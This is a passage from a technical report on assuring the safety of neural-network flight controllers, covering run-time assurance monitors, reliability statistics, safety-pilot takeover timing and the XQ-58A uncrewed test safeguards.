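1. The aircraft stays inside the fence whatever the network commands.
2. This is because every command passes through the filter, and the filter sends on only commands that respect the fence.
3. The filter can do this because a reliable algorithm finds a suitable command in time. The evidence is published proofs and the form of the problem, a quadratic optimisation that computers solve quickly.
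4. The algorithm never runs out of safe commands, because whenever the aircraft satisfies its barrier function, some command will keep it satisfied at the next step.
5. This is true only if engineers built the barrier function correctly, which requires, among other things, a good enough model of how the aircraft moves.
6. The evidence for the model is analysis, expert review and a more detailed simulation, along with checks that the simulation itself is valid.

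Step 4 is a proof by induction that requires the safe set to be control invariant, in the sense explained for the geofence. The proof fails if even one state in the set has no safe command.

A correct barrier function depends on several things, including the model in steps 5 and 6. The table lists some of them, with the evidence that Rowanhill and colleagues require for each.

| Claim | Evidence |
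|---|---|
| The safety limit is the right one | Specification, peer review, sign-off by the responsible authority |
| The model of outside disturbances is good enough | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, expert review |
| The mathematical derivation is correct | The derivation, with peer and expert review |
| The aircraft follows commands closely enough | Simulation results, checks on the simulation |
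| The function works in corner cases | Analysis, expert review, plots of how the vehicle responds |

The X-62A geofence flights show how this evidence can mislead. The load-factor overshoots in those flights contradict the fourth claim in the table, but they did not occur in the model that Singletary and colleagues used. A reviewer who saw only simulations with the same simplification as that model would have accepted the claim.

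Step 4 has a gap too, because the optimising filter that Molnar and colleagues simulated could command more than the aircraft can do. They planned to solve this with a backup manoeuvre and expected the backup controllers to need significant further research. Guardrails, which flew with such a manoeuvre six months later, blends commands instead of optimising them, so using its flights as evidence would first require rewriting step 3.

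Rowanhill and colleagues give a total of 51 pieces of evidence, although their breakdown by type, which has no category for flight hours, adds up to 55. The largest group is 11 items of proof and mathematical analysis, followed by eight analyses of requirements and eight of simulation inputs.

The argument is a template that nobody has filled in with evidence for a particular aircraft. Its main advantage is that no step in the branch refers to the network's weights, so the same evidence would still apply if developers retrained the network or let it learn in flight.

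### Taxiing with three monitors

The second argument came from Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme on making learning systems safe enough to rely on. DARPA (2020) reported that teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT had worked with Boeing on its aircraft demonstration. The learned part was a network that used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. A conventional controller used the estimate to steer.

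*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why Collins did not try to certify the network itself. Under DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software, engineers have to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. One check is to find code that the tests never reached, because that code may do something nobody asked for. This check is useless for a neural network, which runs nearly all of its code on every input, so a test with a single image can cover the whole program without showing how the network will handle the next image.

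Collins therefore put monitors around the network. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using machine learning:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
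| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both others are unavailable |

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then chooses one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the system resumes after slowing or stopping.

The "slow" command exists because stopping on a runway is a hazard. In an invented example, an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second drifts off line at 5 degrees. With braking at 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop and moves 2.2 metres sideways. At 5 metres per second, it needs about 6 metres and moves half a metre sideways. Slowing down early gives the network time to recover its estimate and leaves room to stop if it doesn't.

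The team tested the monitors with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer does not say how many runs there were, or whether they were on the aircraft or in a simulator. The method is still good, because a competent network might never have triggered the monitors.

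#### An argument built from the design model

The written argument was also developed in an unusual way. Collins described the system in an architecture model, a formal description of its components and their connections. Each component has a contract that states the component's assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE checks whether the contracts fit together. For example, if the contingency manager assumes a position error below one metre, something upstream has to guarantee that.

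A second tool, Resolute, produces the safety case from the same model. The argument has four main parts:

- The architecture lets a monitor override the network.
- The monitors are diverse, and the system selects among them.
- The selector and the contingency manager are correct. Software tools generated both from formal specifications, with a proof.
- The contingency actions keep stopping to a minimum while a monitor is available.

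A safety case in a text document can easily go out of date when an engineer changes the design. Resolute ties the claims to the model, so deleting a monitor should leave a visible gap in the argument. A person still has to check that the model matches the aircraft, because Resolute cannot.

The taxiing argument is based on a more concrete design than the military one but makes a weaker top claim. The military filter is supposed to keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely, while the taxiing system only has to stop the aircraft in time. A stopped aircraft on a quiet taxiway is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping, which made the team's next problem harder.

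### Choosing between two avoidance plans

For the second phase, Boeing trained a network to steer a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a planner that takes eight numbers as input, including the speeds and headings of both aircraft and the distance between them. It produces a list of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, that leads around the other aircraft and back to the original route.

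The network learned in a simple two-dimensional simulator, over about a million encounters and the equivalent of three years of flying. The simulated Caravan turned at up to 3 degrees per second, compared with 5 for the real one, so that the real aircraft could always follow the plan. When the developers connected the network directly to the vehicle's controller, the mismatch between simulator and aircraft caused oscillations. When the network output waypoints instead, the existing controller could correct for the differences.

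Waypoints also make the safety argument easier. A plan that covers nearly seven minutes can be drawn on a map and checked before the aircraft follows any of it, whereas a stick command has to be judged within a fraction of a second.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the planner avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most of the failures began with the aircraft already too close. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network requires a safety layer.

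*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the layer that Collins supplied. The Caravan receives the intruder's position through ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast where they are. When an alert comes, the neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the intruder's path and the Caravan's path under each plan, and assesses whether the two aircraft would stay well clear of each other. A selector then chooses a plan for the Caravan to fly.

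The live demonstration took place in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington. It used two Boeing aircraft, one acting as the intruder. Cofer's scenarios include several encounter geometries, a moving area of bad weather and a network with a deliberate defect.

#### Who was on board, and what the flights found

Osipychev and colleagues do not say who was on board, and neither does Cofer in the slides. There was probably a pilot, since the Caravan is a crewed aircraft and Boeing had a pilot at the controls in later taxiing trials at NASA's Ames Research Center, along with a flight test director and two engineers (Boeing, 2025). Those were different tests, so they do not show who was responsible for taking over in 2021.

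The published flight results are also limited. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper, and Cofer's slides do not include the number of encounters, the closest distance or how often the selector selected the backup. The flights show that the parts worked together on a real aircraft, but without these figures a reader cannot judge how much danger the monitor removed.

Cofer, Boeing's Osipychev and another colleague later examined the network mathematically using Marabou, a tool that searches all the inputs in a given range for one that breaks a stated rule. Cofer reports that when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the Caravan always turns away. But with an oncoming intruder at exactly the minimum distance, the network sometimes fails to turn the Caravan away.

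The wider results were poor. The network met expectations in only one of six typical encounters. At one test point, a small disturbance to the inputs switched its command from a strong left turn to a right turn. The analysts suspected that training had rarely included these situations. They examined a version with 64 nodes in each hidden layer, while Osipychev and colleagues describe one with 256, so the network that flew may not have had all the same faults.

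These findings support the decision to base the safety argument on the monitor. A network from the same project had taken part in flight tests, and those tests had not revealed such faults.

### Why neither argument rests on flight hours

Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, explains why long flight testing cannot replace this kind of argument. Under American guidance for airliners, no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, which is about a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can test for perhaps 100,000 hours.

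Suppose the tests go perfectly. Rushby puts the chance of another 100,000 hours without failure at only about 50%. The figure follows from a standard formula, if one begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without failure, the chance of m more is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n and m both at 100,000, the result is one half. With m at a billion, it is about one in 10,000.

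Engineers escape from this by having reasons, before the first flight, to think that the software contains no faults at all. Rushby writes the chance of surviving n hours as:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

Here p is the probability that the software is fault-free, and f is the chance of failure in each hour if it has faults. With invented values of 90% for p and one in 10,000 for f, the second term nearly vanishes over 100,000 hours, and P is almost exactly 90%. If p were zero, P would be about one in 22,000. Almost all the confidence comes from the first term, p, which does not shrink however long the aircraft flies.

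Even when p is above 90%, Rushby reports, a conservative prediction needs failure-free experience of at least a tenth of the total period. A manufacturer could fly 1,000 test hours, let a few aircraft fly the next 9,000, and extend the prediction as experience builds up.

A high value of p comes from scrutinising requirements, design and code, but a neural network has little to scrutinise besides its training data. Rushby therefore proposes scrutinising a monitor instead. In a theory he developed with Littlewood, the chance that the whole system fails is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor is faulty. If a network gives a dangerous command on one flight in 100, and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that the whole system fails is at most one in 100,000 per flight. The two chances can be multiplied because a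 fault-free monitor catches the network's error whatever caused it.

#### What 21 flights can show

The calculation below uses the 21 test flights of the X-62A dogfight programme as a convenient example. It assumes that none of them had a takeover, because the official statements about takeovers do not clearly cover all 21.

If the chance of a takeover is q on every flight, the chance of 21 flights without one is (1 − q)²¹. The largest q that is still consistent with this record at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

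q = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13%

A controller that needed a takeover on one flight in eight would therefore have about a 6% chance of producing the same record with none. The programme would need 299 flights without a takeover to bring the limit down to 1%, and about three million to bring it down to one in a million. A takeover is much less serious than a crash, so even a 13% rate could be acceptable in a test.

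The formula also assumes that every flight is an independent trial of the same system, but the developers kept changing the software. If the last important change came just before the final seven flights, only those seven count, and the limit rises to 35%. If every flight tested a substantially different agent, only one flight counts for the newest agent, and the limit is 95%. Pooling all 21 flights is reasonable only if someone can show that no change made the agent worse.

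The flights also varied in difficulty. A build-up starts with gentle flights, so a clean record on those is weak evidence that a nose-to-nose pass at the end will be safe.

### Layers that share a sensor

Both arguments rely on the monitor being right when the network is wrong. Suppose each of two layers misses one dangerous approach in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same approach once in a million. But if one dangerous approach in 10,000 involves a wrong position report that causes both to miss it, they together miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many, even though each layer alone still misses one in 1,000.

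The multiplication rule does not protect against this. A monitor with no faults can still approve a dangerous command if it receives the wrong position for the other aircraft.

The collision-avoidance design is vulnerable to this problem because it gets the intruder's position from ADS-B. If the intruder's broadcast is wrong by a kilometre, both the neural planner and the backup planner avoid the wrong place, and the monitor approves. Using a defective network in the demonstration would not have revealed this weakness, because the position data were still good.

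In the taxiing system, the three monitors use different physical measurements, which is much better. But the vision monitor's estimate can reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision monitor mistook a fresh strip of tar three metres to the left for the centre line, it would shift the GPS position by three metres. If GPS then dropped out, the inertial monitor would start from the same wrong value, and all three would agree. The team could refuse any correction above a certain size, but this would also reject some that were right.

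Rushby tentatively suggests that layers might share sensors but interpret them independently. This would help when the sensor is right but the network misreads it, as with the morning-trained network in the afternoon. It would not help when the sensor is wrong, so the safety case also needs a second source, such as a radar or a pilot looking out of the window. Rowanhill and colleagues' list of evidence for barrier functions has no separate entry for errors in measured position, although an implementer could include them under off-nominal conditions.

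### Is the monitor easier to verify than the network?

Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they supervise. If they can't, his argument only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitors and backups.

Rushby answers that checking is much easier than doing, because a monitor has explicit requirements and a rule such as "stay within three metres of the centre line" is far simpler than the skill of steering by camera. He is confident that monitors would have prevented several fatal crashes of self-driving cars, including one in which a Tesla did not detect a truck crossing its path. But a monitor would also have had to detect that truck. Rushby accepts that a monitor still has to assess the situation, and that false alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying.

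How hard this is depends on the information the monitor needs. On a taxiway, GPS gives the aircraft's position without any image recognition, so the monitor is clearly simpler than the network. In the collision-avoidance system, the monitor has to predict the paths of two aircraft, which is more work but still uses ordinary geometry. A fighter's safety filter is the hardest case. Engineers can prove it correct for a simplified model of the aircraft, but showing that the model is good enough requires much of the evidence that Rowanhill and colleagues list.

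The objection is therefore partly right, but a team does not have to repeat this work whenever the network changes. Bad commands are also easy to produce on purpose. Collins used badly trained networks, and the Air Force had a pilot attack the geofence. Nobody has a comparably direct way to search for the situations in which a camera network will fail.

### From the test to service

Many of the conditions stated in a safety case for a test do not hold in ordinary service. Osipychev and colleagues assumed a single intruder that never changes course or reacts, and perfect knowledge of its position. Boeing could come close to these conditions because it supplied the intruder. In open airspace, an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second that turns 30 degrees from its predicted course is about 1,900 metres from its predicted position after a minute, nearly the full 2,000 metres of separation that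 the network was trained to keep.

The argument also changes with the number of bystanders, which is small on a test range. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) note that assurance for increasingly autonomous aircraft must cover third parties, such as pedestrians on the ground, as well as passengers and crew.

Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that much of the reasoning still carries over. Every command would still pass through the filter over a city, as it does over a desert, and a proof about the selector's logic would still hold. The team would need new evidence about traffic, weather and people, and a new version of any branch that ended with a safety pilot. It could plan for this by marking each piece of evidence with the conditions it depends on. Boeing took a small step in this direction in its 2025 taxiing tests by digitally re-creating normal airport activity, because the NASA site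 was too quiet.

ASTM (2021) anticipates that its F3269 standard for run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft will help authorities accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. Cofer describes the larger goal as letting developers improve a learned function after approval without recertifying the vehicle. Shield AI (2025) says it is developing a multi-monitor system to the ASTM standard for its autonomy software. The monitors would then be part of the product as well as the test.

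Regulators are still working out what they would require. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has tested machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to help establish the rules. Cofer expects the first approvals to go to networks whose failure would have only minor consequences, or to simple ones with a few numerical inputs. The collision-avoidance planner, with its eight inputs, might qualify as simple, but it would need a justification that it has no unintended behaviour, and the Marabou results show that the tested version was far from having one. The taxiing network reads camera images, so for now it could qualify only where a wrong turn would do little harm.

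## The safety pilot as last line of defence: how much time there is

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, the incident described earlier as an example of run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues put his turn at nearly 9 g, while The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives up to 8.4 g. The aircraft rolled into a 50-degree dive and passed 600 knots, according to Vice's *Watch This F-16's Autopilot Save an Unconscious Pilot's Life*. At that speed and angle, it would lose nearly 780 feet of altitude a second.

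His instructor, flying a second F-16, repeatedly called "recover" over the radio. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* says the student was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright by itself and climbed. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the student later described the flight to the squadron that had tested the automatic system. His vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, but this time he noticed nothing before he woke up. He was confused for about a second, and by the time he saw the ground and pulled back on the stick, the automatic recovery had already begun.

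This student was flying the aircraft himself and knew the turn would be hard, whereas a safety pilot supervising a learned controller may not know when the next hard turn is coming or in which direction.

### How the automatic system decides

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from a stored map. When the predicted path touches the profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The prediction presumably has to include the roll and the pull for such a late recovery to work. The Guardrails geofence similarly simulates its backup turn.

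Shapiro ranks three design priorities. First, the system must do no harm, which includes staying within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. Because avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions, the system waits until the last moment to take over. An earlier takeover would interrupt a lot of normal flying.

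A safety pilot can't wait until the last moment to take over. One who needs three seconds to react has to start three seconds earlier, when the agent may still be about to pull out of the dive by itself. Some of these takeovers will spoil good test points, but a pilot who waits to avoid this will have less time when the agent is wrong.

The Air Force Research Laboratory finished testing the system in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about one in 560 recoveries.

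The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in service, the most recent in July 2020, but this official count is several years old. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives a higher count of 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli business has repeated those figures as a minimum, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

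Neither count includes the occasions when the system should have acted and did not. Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, had made a similar complaint when he reviewed the programme in 2003. The accident study he received did not include flying hours, so he obtained them and redid the analysis. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or was incapacitated.

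In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16V without the system fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 after its pilot blacked out under high g. Repeated calls from a wingman woke the pilot in time, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Similar calls to the Arizona student did not wake him before the automatic recovery began. Radio calls from another pilot can help, but a safety case could not rely on them.

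NOWnews also quotes a former F-16 instructor who warned that Auto GCAS cannot act if the aircraft's mission computer fails, because it takes data from that computer. A team that wanted to count Auto GCAS as protection against a learned controller would have to show that the controller's software cannot interfere with that data.

### The four parts of a takeover

To take over from a learned controller, a pilot has to notice the problem, decide to act, disconnect the controller and recover the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on testing airliner autopilots, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), gives timing assumptions for a similar sequence, which it divides into the failure, the pilot's recognition of it, the reaction and the recovery.

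| Phase of flight | Recognition | Further delay before recovery starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | Normally at least 1 second | 3 seconds | At least 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | Normally at least 1 second | 1 second | At least 2 seconds |
| Approach | Normally at least 1 second | 1 second | At least 2 seconds |

The recognition time in the table is for a "hardover", in which the autopilot quickly drives a control to its full travel. The three-second and one-second delays begin after the pilot recognises the failure, so they cover only part of the takeover. The circular is still active, and its current edition is the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). The first change, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), lists only revisions to terminology.

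A safety pilot can take much longer than a second to notice a gradual error. The FAA warns that a slow sideways deviation in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant period unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert. Many errors by a learned controller would be gradual, such as a smooth turn in the wrong direction.

**Deciding** whether to take over is easy after a hardover, because no autopilot should produce one. It is harder when an agent's command is surprising, because the command might be an error or a good tactic. The HAVE REMY agent's unexpected bank and push could have been either. Written abort limits help because the pilot can check a limit such as "take over below 10,000 feet" with a glance at the altimeter, which is faster than judging whether a manoeuvre looks wrong.

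**Disconnecting** requires a working control within the pilot's reach. For airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section requires a quick-disengage control on both control wheels, so that either pilot can use it without letting go. The pilot also needs to know whether the automation is off. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004) discusses the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions.

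**Recovering** depends on the aircraft's state when the pilot gets control. After a safety trip on the X-62A, the aircraft first needs time to stabilise. The FAA's tests of height loss in airliners assume a gentle recovery that adds no more than about 0.5 g to normal flight. A fighter can pull much harder, so the delay before the recovery often matters more than the recovery itself.

### A dive with height to spare

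Suppose an agent puts a fighter into a 20-degree dive at 400 knots, or 206 metres per second, with its wings level. The height lost before the aircraft is level again is approximately:

height lost = V t sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

V is the speed, t the delay, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor in the pull-up. The first term is the height lost during the delay, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. The table assumes a three-second delay, a 4 g pull-up and constant speed.

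| Dive angle | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 210 m | 90 m | 300 m (about 1,000 feet) |
| 45° | 440 m | 420 m | 860 m (about 2,800 feet) |
| 60° | 530 m | 720 m | 1,250 m (about 4,100 feet) |

In the 20-degree dive, more than two thirds of the altitude loss comes from the delay. Including the FAA's one second for recognition adds another 70 metres. If the agent has rolled the aircraft upside down, the pilot must also roll it upright, which takes two seconds at 90 degrees per second and adds another 140 metres.

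An altitude floor can cover all of this. If the pilot has to take over as soon as the aircraft descends through 3,000 metres above the ground, recovering from even the 60-degree dive takes less than half that height. The team can choose the floor before the flight and check it with timed recoveries. The agent's behaviour matters only because a steeper or faster dive needs a higher floor.

The Arizona dive left much less margin for delay. At 50 degrees and 600 knots, the aircraft would have lost about 2,300 feet in another three seconds, and it levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground, so a pilot who was awake but slow to react might not have survived.

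### A formation with none

Suppose a wingman is 100 feet from its leader and closing at 50 feet per second. The aircraft would collide in two seconds. The FAA's minimum total delay before recovery in manoeuvring flight is also two seconds, so the pilot would only begin to recover at the moment of impact.

The pilot has even less time, because the wingman needs room to stop closing. If it can accelerate away from the leader at 1 g, it takes 1.6 seconds and 39 feet of the gap to cancel the closing speed. That leaves 61 feet, or 1.2 seconds, for the pilot to notice, decide and disconnect.

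The closing speed takes time to build up, and a pilot who is watching the leader may see the gap start to shrink. But a wingman that accelerates towards the leader at 1 g reaches 50 feet per second in 1.6 seconds. If the error is gentler and the wingman closes at 10 feet per second, the limit in the Have Leash rules, it takes ten seconds to cover the same 100 feet.

The pilot therefore can't be the main protection against a fast error in close formation. That protection has to come from a filter that works without the pilot, a wider starting distance or a difference in altitude. The dogfights had the same problem at a greater distance, because their closest pass left the pilot about a second.

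The Air Force has developed an automatic system for this hazard too, called Auto ICAS. It combines Auto GCAS with avoidance of other aircraft and, according to AFRL, had a successful flight test programme in 2017. When AFRL wrote, the system was not yet in service because it lacked a fast, encrypted data link through which aircraft could exchange their positions. But AFRL considered the link used in the tests good enough for development, so a team flying an agent on a closed range might not need to wait for the operational one.

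### Warning the pilot earlier

An alert that predicts trouble could give the pilot more time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents one that learns from simulated flights when a pilot should abort a manoeuvre.

The simulated manoeuvre was a rudder doublet, in which the pilot commands full rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. Test teams use such manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft responds. The simulation used a simple model of the aircraft's sideways motion, supplied by members of the Air Force Test Pilot School, and varied its parameters at random to represent an aircraft that nobody fully understands yet. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

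The monitor works in three steps:

1. From the three latest readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, it predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead.
2. It compares this prediction with stored examples from safe and unsafe runs. The closer the prediction is to an unsafe example, relative to the nearest safe one, the worse its score.
3. It raises an alert if the score is worse than a threshold.

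The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Feldman and colleagues collected 50 unsafe runs and ranked their scores from most to least clearly unsafe. To miss at most 10% of unsafe flights, they would set the threshold at the 46th score. If the real flight is like one more random draw from the same simulation, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places before, between and after the 50 ranked scores. At least 46 of those places trigger the alert, so the chance of a miss is below 10%.

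The method doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution, but it needs enough unsafe examples. With 50, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is one in 51, or about 2%, unless the alert is always on. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 would require 999 unsafe runs. These are easy to produce in simulation, but the guarantee applies to the real aircraft only if it behaves like one of the simulated ones.

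Feldman and colleagues trained the monitor on ten different sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 further runs. The share of missed failures stayed below the chosen limit. Conformal calibration does not limit false alarms, and they separately measured the share of safe runs that finished without an alert. They describe this result as good, but show it only as a curve, without numbers.

The monitor produced fewer false alarms than most of the alternatives Feldman and colleagues tried, including one that used only the current sideways acceleration. But it did not beat a simpler rule that predicted the sideways acceleration a quarter of a second ahead and checked how close it was to the limit. They reply that engineers can use such a rule only when they can write the limit down. Their method could also learn from cases that experts had labelled unsafe, but they have not yet tested this.

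The alert's main weakness for a human pilot is its short lead time. Feldman and colleagues intend the quarter of a second to leave time for corrective action, but the FAA allows one second between recognition and recovery even for an attentive pilot. In the formation example, the aircraft would close another 50 feet in that second. The same alert could be much more useful if it triggered an automatic disconnect. An earlier warning would suit a pilot better but would probably bring more false alarms, because predictions further ahead are less accurate.

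False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the monitor is fairly good. In a hypothetical programme of 200 test points, if two would become unsafe and the monitor wrongly alerted on 5% of the others, the crew would get about ten false alarms and two real ones. They might start to hesitate before acting.

The simulated pilot also followed a fixed script, and the simulations included no learned controller. A learned controller chooses its own commands, so a team testing one would have to include it in the simulated runs and recalibrate the threshold after each retraining.

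### Can a pilot keep watching something that works?

In setting its reaction times, the FAA assumed that somebody would be paying attention. In a 1960s version of the circular, it justified the three-second and one-second delays partly by the rule that at least one pilot must monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. A 1999 Federal Register notice repeats the expectation that crews will notice when an automated function is not being performed safely and correct it in time.

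Laboratory research gives reasons to doubt that a safety pilot will reliably notice when the automation fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for faults and sometimes missed them. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at catching its misses than people whose automation had varied in reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey review later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and conclude that the problem affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

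The safety pilot may therefore provide less protection as the agent improves. A long run of flights without a takeover suggests that the agent is reliable, but it also gives the pilot less reason to expect an error on the next flight.

Test pilots can fairly reply that their work is different, because they know the software is unproven, they have studied what it might do wrong, and a test point is usually short. HAVE REMY's crews also took control between runs, which left little time for attention to drift. *Functional Check Flight*, the Flight Safety Foundation's guide to test flights after maintenance, begins with selecting and training the right people, before it covers planning the flight.

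The evidence partly supports this reply. When the volunteers in the 1993 study only had to monitor the automation, they detected its failures well, however reliable it was. A safety pilot with no other task is in a similar position, but a VENOM pilot who flies alone and also checks the test objectives is not. The FAA also ties reaction time to attentiveness, and allows one second in manoeuvring flight instead of three. Close attention therefore shortens the assumed takeover time from four seconds to two, which makes a large difference in a dive but is still too slow in formation flight.

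A team could also use the research to keep its pilots alert. At a safe altitude, an engineer could insert bad commands at times the pilot doesn't know in advance. The automation would then no longer seem consistently reliable, and the team could measure its own pilots' reaction times instead of borrowing figures meant for airliner crews. Disconnects at an agreed moment, like those in the NF-15B, test only the pilot's recovery, because the pilot knows when to expect them.

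### Which hazards the pilot can cover

The safety pilot's available time runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when a recovery would still work. The pilot has to notice, decide and disconnect in that time. The examples below use the dive and formation figures above and, for the boundary, the earlier estimate of about 3.1 kilometres for a turn with a tailwind.

| Situation | Time before recovery must start | The pilot's role |
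|---|---|---|
| 20° dive at 400 knots, 3,000 m above the ground | About 40 seconds | Can be the main protection |
| The same dive, 300 m above the ground | About 3 seconds | Backup only |
| Flying at the range boundary from 10 km away | About 30 seconds | Can be the main protection, with the boundary on a display |
| Formation at 300 feet, closing at 10 feet per second | About 30 seconds | Can be the main protection, if the leader is in sight |
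| Formation at 100 feet, closing at 50 feet per second | About 1.2 seconds | Backup only |

Thirty seconds helps only if the pilot can see the problem. A pilot relying on a display could not see that the reported position was drifting, as it did in the Have Leash example.

The safety pilot also cannot protect the aircraft against his or her own incapacity. A second pilot on board could, unless the manoeuvre has disabled both of them. In a single-seat aircraft, either the protection has to be automatic or the team has to limit the g the agent can pull so that the pilot stays conscious and able to fly.

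For the remaining hazards, a set of timed takeovers in which the pilot does not know when the error will come can test a specific claim, such as "the safety pilot can recover from any dive of up to 60 degrees at 400 knots that is still 3,000 metres above the ground". A claim such as "the safety pilot can take over at any time" is too broad to test.

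## The XQ-58A: testing learned agents with nobody on board

An aircraft with no crew has no safety pilot who could become distracted or lose consciousness. A learned controller can maneuver as hard as the airframe allows without making anyone ill, and a crash on an empty range is mostly a financial loss. But nobody on board can look outside, feel an oscillation begin and take the controls, so software on the aircraft and people elsewhere have to do that work.

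On 25 July 2023, the US Air Force tested the Air Force Research Laboratory's learned agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed 30-foot jet that Kratos built as a wingman cheap enough to risk losing. The laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) describes a three-hour flight in formation with a crewed F-15E. The agents had trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a many-layered neural network.

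Before the flight, the agents went through millions of simulated hours, ten flights on the X-62A, tests with XQ-58A hardware, and ground tests. The X-62A flights exposed the agents to real air and delays with a safety pilot on board, but could not show how they would handle the XQ-58A, a different aircraft.

Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer with the squadron that ran the test, and John Thomas of MIT had done the STPA mentioned earlier.

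### Three groups of safeguards

The agent commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle. Bowers and Thomas divide the safeguards around it into aircraft mechanisms, agent mechanisms and test procedures. The last column of the table is an interpretation of their design.

| Group | Safeguard | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Envelope trip | Disables the agent outside set limits on speed and altitude | Correct speed and altitude readings |
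| Aircraft | Command limiter | Clips each command to a minimum and maximum | Each command being safe whatever the others are |
| Agent | Training within limits | Makes the agent less likely to approach a limit | A realistic simulator |
| Agent | Self-disable | Switches the agent off if it exceeds a limit | The agent's own software still working |
| Procedures | Remote disable | Lets the remote pilot switch the agent off at any time | A working datalink and an alert pilot |
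| Procedures | Abort limits | Tell the team when it must disable the agent | Someone watching the right number |
| Procedures | Briefings | Prepare the team for unsafe behaviour | The team having foreseen that behaviour |

Unlike the safety filters described earlier, this command limiter checks only the size of the command. If it allows 4 g, it allows 4 g whether the aircraft is upright or upside down.

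The agent's self-disable does the same job as the aircraft's envelope trip. It helps if the trip has a fault but not if the agent's software freezes, so the trip is the more important of the two.

### The people on the ground and in the air

Four people shared the work that a safety pilot and test engineer would do in a crewed aircraft:

- The **test conductor** directed the others by voice. The conductor decided when to start a test point, when to abort it, and how to stay clear of weather and other aircraft.
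- The **remote pilot** flew the aircraft when the agent was off, and turned the autonomy mode on and off.
- The **autonomy operator** loaded the agent's task and watched its software.
- The **chase pilot** flew nearby in a crewed aircraft and reported weather and traffic by radio.

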